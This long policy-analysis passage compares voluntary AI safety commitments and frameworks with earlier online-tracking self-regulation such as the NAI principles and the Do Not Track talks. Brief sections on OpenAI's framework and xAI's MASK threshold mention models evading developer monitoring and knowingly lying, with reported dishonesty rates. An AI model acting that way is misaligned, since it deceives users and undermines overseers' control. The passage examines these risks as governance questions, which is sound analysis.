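Microsoft and Amazon had signed everything up to 2025 and attended the White House event in September 2026, but neither signed the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). If the accord delays a law, they will benefit as much as the six companies that signed.

Meta refused to sign the EU code, which is more demanding. In July 2025 the company objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta is, however, one of about 190 organisations that have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

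xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code. In a statement that The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes, it called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". This is a surprising choice if safety is the expensive part. But xAI had already promised a safety framework in Seoul, so the safety chapter probably added less to its costs than the copyright rules would have.

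About 26 companies first signed the EU's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21, plus xAI. Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, two small firms on an earlier version of the list, had gone, while all the large developers remained. Any current or potential future provider can join by sending in a form signed by a senior executive. A little-known company can thus easily put its name beside Google's, much as the adware companies did with DoubleClick's. Unlike those companies, signatories of the EU code also have legal duties, and there is no evidence that the small signatories are less trustworthy than the large ones.

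### Chinese and open-weight developers

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments. No Chinese developer is on the EU list, and none signed the Paris Call or the American accord. But 17 companies signed the safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance published in December 2024, so whether Chinese companies sign depends partly on who issued the pledge. Lenovo was the only Chinese company named as a signatory of the EU's labelling code. Huxiu's article describes a dilemma over that code. Companies that sign to win European customers may run into Chinese limits on sending advanced models abroad, but those that don't sign face higher compliance costs in Europe.

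Outsiders matter more here than in the ten-firm example because they can take customers from the members as well as save the cost of the code. The same article reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software, and that the company Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. Most of that saving has nothing to do with safety pledges, which account for a tiny part of a model's price. But as customers move, the signatories' pledges cover a smaller share of the models in use.

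Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A developer can test such a model before release but cannot monitor or withdraw copies afterwards, so some promises are harder for it to keep than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Some open-weight developers sign anyway. The Paris Call's signatories include Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, though it is unclear how any of them could shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

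### What signatories get in return

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that for companies that sign the EU code, the Commission will concentrate on checking that they follow it. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The same applies to each chapter of the code, so xAI, which did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, must prove its compliance in those areas separately. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories were expected to face smaller fines. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover.

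This is close to the safe harbor that the FTC wanted in 2000, and it largely solves the free-rider problem. In the earlier safe-harbor example, the law cost companies inside an approved code 40% less. Joining the code would cost one of the ten firms 0.5 and save it an expected 1.2, whatever the other firms did. Once the law is in force, as the AI Act is, the saving rises to 4. Meta's refusal shows that a company may still decide that the code costs more than it saves. Companies that sign can still face scrutiny. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

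The American pledges give signatories good publicity and some influence, but no legal advantage. The six companies in the accord will work out its standards together, and Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement. Signing may add a legal risk, since Section 5 can cover broken promises. Microsoft and Amazon do not face that risk over the accord.

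## What a code covers and how companies read its terms

A code restricts only the conduct that its terms describe. A company can keep every promise it signed and still do much of what worried people, because the terms were narrow or vague from the start, or because the technology has since changed in ways they don't cover.

### Cookies and their substitutes

The NAI's opt-out applied only to cookies, by which the NAI meant files that followed one particular technical standard. Dixon pointed out in 2007 that a network could store an identifying number elsewhere on a person's computer and still track that person while complying with the principles.

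One such place was the cache, where a browser keeps copies of files to avoid downloading them again. A server can attach a label, called an ETag, to a file it sends. The next time Joe's browser needs the file, it sends the label back to check whether the file has changed. If USAad gives every browser a different label, the label identifies Joe just as well as cookie number 58213 did, and it remains when he deletes his cookies.

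Tacoda, a member of the NAI, used the cache to restore opt-out cookies that people had deleted, and called this a "hardened opt-out". Most people who had opted out would probably have welcomed this. Dixon objected anyway, because Tacoda was restoring deleted cookies without asking, and another company could restore a tracking cookie in the same way.

Adobe's Flash, which played most web video, kept "Flash cookies" in a separate folder, and by one estimate 98% of computers had Flash. Microsoft's Silverlight and Internet Explorer had similar hidden stores of data. Advertising companies had a motive to use all these stores because studies found that about 30% of people deleted their ordinary cookies. A 2005 patent application described how to reconnect people with their profiles after they deleted their cookies, even on a different computer. Dixon did not know whether any NAI member tracked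 people with Flash cookies, so this is evidence that the code had a gap, but not that members exploited it.

Technical progress explains only part of the gap. Martin Pool, a programmer, described tracking through the cache in March 2000, four months before the FTC published the NAI principles, so the code had that hole from the beginning. Mobile phones are a better example of technology outgrowing the code. The opt-out page was designed for a person using a web browser on a computer, but 24/7 Media, a founding member of the NAI, opened an advertising network for phones in April 2007.

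### What counted as personal information

The NAI defined personally identifiable information as data "used to identify, contact or locate a person", such as a name, a telephone number or an email address. Joe's file under 58213 mentions golf bags and Hawaii but not his name, so it fell outside the definition. The principles gave people notice and an opt-out for such files, but the stricter rules applied only when a name or address was involved.

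This mattered most for sensitive subjects. The principles barred members from using "personally identifiable information" about medical or financial data or sexual behaviour to target advertising. A network could read that as allowing it to target browser 58213 as belonging to someone with diabetes, as long as it didn't know who the person was. In 2006 Tacoda announced that it would avoid targeting people by sexual preference or certain medical conditions, and added that industry practice allowed such targeting. Dixon asked how that could be so when the NAI appeared to prohibit it. The answer is probably that the ban covered only personally identifiable information. The NAI also never defined sensitive medical information, so one company could include everything about health and another only conditions such as HIV.

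In 2007, consumer groups proposed that the FTC define personal information as any information that lets a company consistently link a set of actions to one computer user, even if the company never learns the user's name. This definition is broader than the NAI's but no vaguer. It doesn't mention any technology, so it would have covered tracking through cookies, the cache and Flash.

The opt-out also had the limit that Soghoian had complained about, since it could end tailored advertising without ending the collection of data.

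### The DAA's proposal of July 2013

The industry carried this distinction into the Do Not Track negotiations. In July 2013 the DAA proposed that companies receiving the signal limit how they kept the specific web addresses a person had visited. They could still collect and use general interests, such as "interested in travel", according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013). Anyone who wanted to stop behavioural advertising would still have to use the old cookie-based opt-out.

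With Do Not Track switched on, then, Joe visits the golf shop and searches for Hawaii. USAad doesn't keep the two addresses, but it notes under 58213 that he likes golf and travel, and a week later shows him the golf holiday ad. This would have been some improvement, because a category reveals less than a list of addresses, which can expose a particular illness or newspaper article. But USAad would still be following Joe from site to site to work out his categories, which most people would expect the setting to prevent.

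Privacy advocates, Mozilla and Apple objected on those grounds. They also argued that the proposal failed the FTC's five tests for a Do Not Track system. One test was that the system should stop the collection of behavioural data except where it fitted the context of the visit. The W3C group's chairs rejected the proposal within days, finding it less protective than the industry's own earlier initiatives.

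The industry defended keeping the interest categories mainly by repeating the objection that advertisers had raised to Internet Explorer's default setting, which they now extended to antivirus programs that switched the signal on. It also argued that companies were most likely to follow a modest standard. The first point identifies a real difficulty, since `DNT: 1` looks the same whether Joe or his antivirus program turned it on. But under the DAA's text, companies would also have profiled people who had deliberately turned the signal on. The industry also complained that the rival draft was vague because it told companies to avoid unique identifiers where alternatives were "reasonably available".

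### "More powerful" than what?

The first AI commitments also had a problem of scope. In July 2023 they applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the terms to cover only models more powerful than the most advanced one their own developer had produced (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

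Suppose, using invented scores, that the industry's best model scores 100. A company whose own best model scores 70 then releases one that scores 90. The September wording covers the new model, but the July wording doesn't. The change was sensible because companies such as Salesforce and Adobe might have signed the July text without ever building a model that it covered. Neither version covers a model that scores 95 overall, even if it is better at hacking than any before it, when its developer already has one that scores 100.

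The word "current" causes more trouble. If it means the frontier of 2023, the July commitments covered nearly every serious model within a couple of years. If it means the frontier on the day of release, a company could release the second-best model in the world without being covered. The commitments also don't specify how to measure overall power.

The promises were also vague. Wang and colleagues found no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them, so they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. One was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit the signatory, because some companies that mostly did not build models had promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained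 model.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

Safety frameworks are longer and more technical than the White House commitments, but companies and critics still disagree about what the frameworks require. The best-documented dispute is over one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The row covers models with "High" cybersecurity capability, such as a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One column describes the dangers, including the risk that such a model, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get past OpenAI's own monitoring. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. That column does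 not mention autonomy.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for a coding model, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. It argued that no such report was necessary. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had.

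The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's new law, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

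One good piece of evidence supports OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* analysed the new text in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. The piece, by a critic who thought the company "very untrustworthy" on safety, concluded that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added that autonomy might turn out to be the deciding factor. The wording was therefore unclear to a hostile reader before there was a release to argue about.

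Still, the critics' interpretation fits the document better. A second table in the framework proposes a misalignment report for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. If the cybersecurity row also depended on autonomy, its line about misalignment would add almost nothing to the second table. That table's heading calls its entries "potential" responses, which gives OpenAI's interpretation a little support.

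The two interpretations differ mainly in the burden of proof. The framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments that a misalignment report can use, so even on the critics' interpretation, OpenAI could have released the model by showing that it wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. On OpenAI's interpretation, it was enough that nobody had shown the model to be that autonomous. If tests leave a 30% chance that a model has long-range autonomy, they neither rule autonomy out nor establish it, so the critics' interpretation would require safeguards and OpenAI's would not. Weaker tests leave more models in this position.

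OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts. According to the safety report, a US government testing centre saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks. That doesn't prove autonomy, because government experts were running the tests, but it makes autonomy harder to rule out with confidence. OpenAI had taken the opposite approach to hacking ability, rating the model High as a precaution because it could not rule the ability out.

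OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in later versions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguard.

OpenAI also deliberately left a gap in the framework. The 2025 text did not specify safeguards for "Critical" capabilities, the level above High, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model got there. In August 2026, when its Astra model was close to that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later it rated Astra Critical, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. The February dispute came from a badly drafted sentence, but the August problem arose because, within sixteen months, OpenAI's models had advanced beyond what the text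 covered.

### Google and the updated Deep Think

In the same month as the Codex dispute, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted in Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

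The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Those evaluations appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), which covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and manipulation. Asked again, Google said that it had also done further safety evaluations and that these had cleared the update for release. The following week Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate safety document for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

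That inference is plausible but circumstantial, and the argument against Google holds without it. The quoted promise depends on how much performance improves, and a company can greatly improve performance without changing the underlying model, for instance by letting it work longer on each problem. Google's first answer therefore didn't address the promise.

The benchmark jump is weaker evidence than it looks, however. It compares the new Deep Think with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro rather than the previous Deep Think, so some of the gain may have come from Deep Think mode rather than the update. A puzzle score also has little direct connection with weapons or hacking. Chemistry is closer to the dangers Google tracks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports gold-medal performance on the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, though solving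 those problems is far from making a weapon.

If Google's second answer is accurate, Google may have kept its promise, since the quoted clause is about conducting evaluations and the Midas Project was asking about publishing them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. Google revised the framework in April 2026 and added a glossary, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the changes, found that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement.

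### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's framework of August 2025 set a precise condition for deployment, "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measure how often a model knowingly makes false statements when pressured to lie.

About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. But xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) had undercut this argument by explaining that people could also use the model for general conversation, and that xAI had therefore run most of the same tests as for its main model, Grok 4. xAI still judged the overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low, partly because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields.

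The quoted condition has no exception for coding. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the release as a plain violation, which seems right. Gallagher adds that honesty may matter more in a coding agent, because it acts on a computer as well as answering questions. A model's lower risk may well justify a lower standard, but xAI could have written that into the framework a week earlier.

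Later models scored close to the limit. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. It therefore passes only when it reasons first, and the quoted condition doesn't specify which mode counts. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but LLM Stats' *MASK* lists a score of 51% for the model, so 49% is almost certainly the share of lies, which passes by one percentage point.

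### The case for loose terms

Some people defend loose terms because the science is young. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees it as a strength that California chose not to prescribe what a framework must contain, since AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches.

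The history of tracking partly supports this. The NAI's opt-out was precise about cookies, and that precision made it outdated. xAI's threshold also supports the point, since it was the most exact term in any of the three disputes and possibly the least useful. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks the threshold was supposed to control. A company that sets a number too early may end up working to meet the number instead of reducing the risk.

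But the uncertainty is mostly about how to test a model, which is not what the disputes were about. OpenAI needed only clearer wording, not better science, to decide whether its safeguards depended on autonomy. The consumer groups' definition of personal information shows that a term can be strict about the result without specifying the technology.

Loose terms also give power to whoever interprets them, which in all three AI disputes was the company that wanted to release the model. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to supply the disputed safeguards until it rewrote the sentence. Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where a specialist board writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. AI evaluation is a much younger field, so a similar board would have less settled knowledge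 to write down, but it could at least rule, before a release, on what a company's existing promises mean.

Ball's argument works best if companies revise their terms as they learn. The NAI did not revise its principles between 2000 and 2007, and by the end of that period even TruEffect, an advertising company, was telling the FTC that they probably needed to be reviewed. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Revising that often lets a company close gaps quickly, but also gives it frequent chances to drop a promise that has become inconvenient.

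## Writing the rules with civil society

In the disputes over AI safety frameworks, companies interpreted wording they had written themselves. One remedy is to include outsiders in the drafting. Advocacy groups have a reason to look for gaps that companies would happily leave open, and their agreement makes a code more credible. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, argued during the Do Not Track talks that rules written only by industry had "absolutely no credibility". US privacy advocates saw the first tracking rules only days before their publication in July 2000. From 2011 they participated fully in the Do Not Track negotiations, and both times the result disappointed them.

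### One session in July 2000

After the November 1999 workshop, the NAI's member companies sent drafts of their principles to staff at the Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department. Privacy groups had no part in these talks, as a Senate committee heard in June 2000. A week later, seven senators wrote to the commission urging it to include the groups and calling negotiations that "exclude consumers from the bargaining table" an inadequate way to make privacy policy.

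The commission then invited some of the groups to look at the text on 19 July, eight days before it published the final version. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2000) described the session in a letter to the Senate written with Junkbusters, a small privacy company. Commission staff briefed the visitors but did not let them keep a copy, so they had little chance to ask technical or legal experts about it. The two groups left convinced that the commission did not want to make significant changes. Dixon notes that the commission never asked the wider public for comments. On 27 July the Federal Trade Commission (2000) "unanimously applauded" the NAI's proposal.

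In the letter, EPIC and Junkbusters warned that people who deleted their cookies would lose their opt-outs too, a warning the commission could have used. This was part of the problem that Dixon put first on a list of the NAI's failures seven years later. Google did not release a browser extension to preserve opt-outs until January 2011.

More time would not have produced agreement on everything. EPIC and Junkbusters rejected opt-outs as a basis for profiling and wanted people to have a legal right to see and limit their profiles, as they can with credit reports. The networks were unlikely to accept that in a voluntary code. But the cookie problem was a technical flaw, and fixing it would not have threatened anyone's business.

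### The Do Not Track group begins

Advocates were in a stronger position in the Do Not Track talks, partly because the idea was theirs. In October 2007 ten consumer groups proposed a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the Do Not Call list for telephone marketing. Advertisers would have had to give the FTC the addresses of their tracking servers, and people could have downloaded the list to limit tracking. A browser signal later replaced the list, and in early 2011 Microsoft asked the W3C to standardise the signal.

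That April the W3C held a workshop at Princeton for about a hundred people, who disagreed about what "tracking" meant. Some wanted the term to cover any logging of a person's visits, and others only profiling for targeted advertising. The Center for Democracy and Technology suggested a definition in between, which went beyond advertising but left out uses such as fraud protection. The organisers tested opinion with a "hum", a custom among internet engineers in which people hum for the option they favour and the chair listens for the loudest.

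When participants hummed for the best option, the room split about evenly. The organisers then asked which options people could not accept even as a starting point, and nobody hummed against the middle course. Doty, in *Web Tracking and User Privacy Workshop*, called this "a rather shocking level of agreement", but the participants had agreed only on where to begin.

*The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) is the most detailed criticism of what followed. In multistakeholder policymaking, companies, advocates and officials negotiate the rules together. Tene and Hughes both worked for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), many of whose members work for companies. They interviewed six people. The four they named were two privacy advocates and two officials who worked on other privacy talks, so any industry participants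 were anonymous. Most of the quotations come from Jonathan Mayer, then a Stanford graduate student who pressed for strict rules. The paper's account of the procedure is well documented, but much of its evidence about the industry's motives comes from the industry's opponents.

The W3C group first met in September 2011 and divided its work into two documents. One defined how a browser sends the signal and how a site replies, and the other what a site must do when it receives the signal. Work on the first document went well. After sixty people met for three days in Washington in April 2012, Mozilla's *Zeroing in on DNT:1* reported that the technical design was nearly complete.

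The group had made progress on the second document too. It agreed that a "first party", a site that a person means to deal with, would have few duties as long as it did not share its data or mix it with data from other sites. But it was split over how large a party could be. If one corporation owns both the sporting goods shop and the travel site that Joe visits, a definition based on ownership would let the two sites pool their data about him. A definition based on Joe's expectations would not, because the brands look unrelated. The group was also split over whether third parties could keep unique identifiers such as 58213 for purposes like billing and fraud control.

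### Shared numbers and hashed numbers

In June 2012 the EFF, Mozilla and Stanford participants proposed that advertisers replace unique identifiers with a "low-entropy cookie", a number shared by at least 1,024 people. Singling out one of the world's 2.5 billion internet users takes a number with 32 binary digits. Groups of at least 1,024 people would need at most about 2.4 million different numbers, so 22 digits are enough. USAad could still show golf holidays to Joe's group, but it could not tell from the cookie which member he was. A company that also records Joe's screen size, language and browser version may still be able to pick him out.

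The advertisers said they were open to targeting groups. But at a meeting near Boston in February 2013, and in the months that followed, they insisted on using unique cookies to decide who belonged in each group, which defeated the purpose. Technical experts on the other side said several methods could replace unique cookies, but the industry's experts called changing the system a non-starter.

The group also argued over hashing, a calculation that turns an identifier into a scrambled code. Shane Wiley of Yahoo said hashing was enough to separate data from a real person. Mayer and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, disagreed. The same input always gives the same code, so if 58213 becomes "a91f", the golf bags and the Hawaii search both end up under "a91f". Anyone who knows the method can also hash every possible number and look for a match. A five-digit number has only 100,000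 possibilities, which a computer can hash in well under a second. Using a longer number and adding a secret value to the calculation would prevent this kind of guessing, but the visits would still be linked.

Tene and Hughes treat this as a dispute over facts, and they quote Mayer's complaint that the W3C could not make the two sides produce their technical experts. But the group did hear outside experts, according to the chairs' account in W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013). A specialist in removing identities from data spoke in January 2013, and two accountants from Deloitte explained in March which records auditors need. Advertisers had said that they must keep detailed records for a year to prove that they had delivered their advertisements. The president of the MRC, which sets industry requirements for advertising records, told the group that the MRC had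 waived this requirement when companies asked for privacy reasons. Even so, the group could not agree to rely on such waivers. Better facts did not settle the matter because the two sides wanted different things. The dispute over hashing was similar, since it was mostly about how much protection is enough.

### The price of a seat

Companies with revenue of at least $50 million paid the W3C more than $68,000 in fees. Smaller companies and large non-profit organisations paid $7,900, and the smallest organisations paid $2,250. The chairs could also admit "invited experts" for free, but published no clear criteria for choosing them. By early 2014 the group had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts, most of them advocates or academics.

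For many advocates, time was the bigger burden. In a June 2013 message quoted in AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates Reach For Cyanide Pill On ‘Do Not Track’ Process*, Mayer counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails. At the usual ninety minutes each, the calls took 117 hours. Reading the emails at one a minute would take another 119 hours, for a total of nearly six working weeks, not counting travel. The invited experts did this work unpaid, while company lawyers and lobbyists did it as part of their jobs. By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls and logged 242 issues. Some participants felt they had to answer every email they disagreed with, in case others took their silence for consent.

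Advocates accused the industry of packing the group. The DAA took part, as did its member trade groups and many of their own member companies. Mayer thought the aim was to block decisions. The group decided by consensus and did not count votes, so a majority could not pass rules by outvoting the others. Having many objectors still helped to block rules, because a chair can overrule one company more easily than thirty.

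However, nobody was sure what consensus meant. W3C policy did not require unanimity and treated majority votes as a last resort. Mayer recalled that the chairs had at first wanted agreement from three blocs: tracking companies, browser makers and user advocates. Later the group settled some points with online polls in which people typed "+1" or "-1". It was also unclear whom each participant represented. Tene and Hughes ask whether Mayer spoke for 2.5 billion internet users or just for himself, and whether Google's vote should count the same as a small advertising company's.

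### From near-agreement to the decision of July 2013

The chairs had little formal power to break the deadlock. Aleecia McDonald, the first chair of the document on what sites must do, acted mainly as a facilitator. The law professor Peter Swire, who took over in November 2012, was more forceful. He held dozens of meetings with participants and proposed criteria for a successful standard, including that it should significantly change existing practice and that it should be possible to explain to ordinary users why the signal reduced tracking.

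By spring Swire's approach seemed to be working. On 29 April 2013 the DAA's general counsel presented a one-page compromise to the group. Under W3C's *Draft Framework for DNT Discussions Leading Up to Face-to-Face* (2013), third parties would stop collecting tracking data from any browser with the signal on, except for a narrow set of permitted uses. The DAA would enforce this by treating a breach as a violation of its own code.

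In return, the advertisers wanted proof that a person had chosen the setting. When the group met in Sunnyvale, California, in May, many participants doubted that this was possible. Mozilla had said that adding the signal to a browser took only 13 lines of code, and antivirus programs and Wi-Fi routers could insert it too. In July a lawyer for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, one of the DAA's trade groups, told the other participants that 20% to 25% of its members' users already sent the signal, and that it expected the share to approach half. The industry had been willing to treat Do Not Track as an opt-out while few people used it, but it now called that position "no longer tenable", and the DAA submitted a much weaker text.

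Some participants also distrusted how the compromise was reached. Mayer said that drafts "seemingly came out of nowhere" after private talks among some of the stakeholders. Those talks made it easier to reach a deal but harder to get everyone else to accept it. *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards* (Doty, 2020) uses an antitrust concern that arose over the compromise that spring to examine the role of transparency in such talks.

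The group had already missed four deadlines, the first in January 2012. It now had two texts, the DAA's and a draft that Swire had issued on 10 June. Participants submitted written objections by 12 July, and the chairs chose the June draft on 15 July. They added, as Computerworld reported, "We will not revisit the choices presented in the DAA change proposal."

The advertisers objected to the procedure as well as the result. In an email exchange (Fielding, 2013), Alan Chapell, a consultant to advertising companies, asked why the chairs had called this a group decision when nobody seemed to have counted votes. Two days earlier, the chairs had described the procedure in a memorandum as the group's long-standing policy, which it had also used in September 2012. Swire left in August for a government review of surveillance. By then, Consumer Watchdog reported, he had concluded that the group had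 no path to consensus between the DAA and those who wanted stricter rules. The DAA withdrew in September.

Tene and Hughes recommend that chairs have the power to decide, but that power has little effect in a voluntary process. When the chairs made a decision in July 2013, the companies that lost did not have to obey it. P3P, an earlier W3C privacy standard, had run into the same problem even though the group that wrote it finished its work. Published in 2002, it let browsers read a site's privacy policy automatically and compare it with the user's preferences. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of websites posted false policies to get around the browser's cookie blocking.

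### Was delay a strategy?

Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, told Tene and Hughes that the industry's best strategy was to stall. Suppose that honouring the signal would cost the industry 10 a month in lost revenue, and that the talks cost it 1 a month in staff time. Each month of talks then leaves it 9 better off than honouring the signal would. Because no law would take effect if the talks failed, the industry can keep stalling indefinitely.

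Now suppose that a law costing the industry 15 a month will take effect after a year unless the parties agree on a code that costs 10. The industry still gains from delay during the first year, but from the thirteenth month it would pay 5 a month more under the law than under the code, so it has a reason to agree on time. The Do Not Track group had no such deadline and worked, as Tene and Hughes put it, "in the absence of existing regulation".

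Hanff's argument wrongly treats the industry as one company. Some industry participants said they worried most that rivals might use the standard to gain an advantage. First parties had few duties, so a company that people visited directly could keep using what it learned from them. The sporting goods shop could keep a record of Joe's golf bags, and Google could keep a record of his searches on its own site, but USAad, which Joe never visits, would lose almost everything. In *‘Do Not Track’*, Chapell argued that the proposal favoured giants such as Google and Facebook. He had an interest in saying so, as vice chair of the NAI, many of whose members were in USAad's position, but his argument is sound.

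Smaller companies also found it harder to take part. A firm with twenty employees paid the same $7,900 as a large non-profit and had to spare someone for the calls and the travel. Some industry participants therefore thought a few multinational companies had captured the group.

A divided industry can delay talks indefinitely without anyone planning it, because any faction can hold up a consensus. The compromise of April 2013 is also hard to explain if advertisers only wanted to stall, since the DAA's own lawyer had presented terms that would have cost its members money. Most companies would probably have accepted an opt-out that few people used, but had no reason to hurry once it became clear that many people would use it. That explanation also fits the fact that everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed described Microsoft's decision to switch the signal on by default as a disaster for the talks.

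Some advocates also wanted to end the talks. In June 2013 Mayer proposed winding up the group if it missed its July deadline, and the European digital-rights group EDRi declared that it was "closing time". Many people believed that failure would make legislation more likely, so ending the talks could have been a way for advocates to pressure the industry. But Congress had little interest in a law by then, so the threat was weak.

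### The Commerce Department's talks

Meanwhile, the Obama administration's February 2012 privacy plan put the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, in charge of bringing companies and advocates together to write codes. Mulligan and Doty (2012), in *Comments of Deirdre K. Mulligan and Nicholas P. Doty*, advised the agency to set clear procedures and make sure public-interest groups had enough resources and technical expertise. Doty had experience with such talks as the W3C's staff contact for the Do Not Track group. They also suggested measures of success, including whether a code resolved the main conflict between the parties and whether companies could put it into practice.

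The first talks were about mobile apps and produced a draft code in July 2013. Apps that followed it would give users a short notice of what data they collected and with whom they shared it. The agency had avoided one of the W3C's mistakes by having no official mailing list, so only what people said in the meetings counted. But the code required apps only to disclose their data collection, not to reduce it, so it did not address the conflict that mattered most to advocates. An IAPP article called the subject "relatively non-contentious" and noted that the talks had still taken a long time. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, suggested that the agency run elections for the Kremlin, because it had turned a lack of consensus into a consensus that the text was final for now. In 2014 Tene and Hughes could not tell whether any company would adopt the code.

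The next talks, on facial recognition, began in February 2014 and went worse. In June 2015 nine groups, including the EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, walked out. They said the industry participants would not even agree that companies should get permission before using facial recognition to identify a stranger on a public street by name. Texas and Illinois already had laws requiring consent for collecting face data, so the groups would have been endorsing a code weaker than the law in those states. The remaining participants finished a set of recommendations in 2016.

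The advocates' only real power in these talks was to walk out. The others could still publish a text, but the companies could not then present it as approved by privacy groups.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI was written very differently, because the AI Act became law before drafting started. The act required the Commission's AI Office to ensure that a code was ready by 2 May 2025, and it allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code existed by 2 August. Companies that wanted a say in how they would comply therefore had a reason to take part and a deadline.

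Nearly a thousand people registered for the opening session on 30 September 2024. The AI Office divided the work among four groups and appointed independent experts to chair them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The chairs wrote the text themselves, collected comments on it and revised it. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

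Advocates took part for free, but they did not have the same access as the companies. The Commission held separate workshops where the chairs met the model providers, because the providers would have to follow the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the largest companies privileged access while most other participants had to make do with short written comments and crowded online meetings. The Commission's reason is a fair one for discussing practical questions privately, such as how long a test takes, but it is weaker for private discussion of which risks the code should cover, since the public bears those risks.

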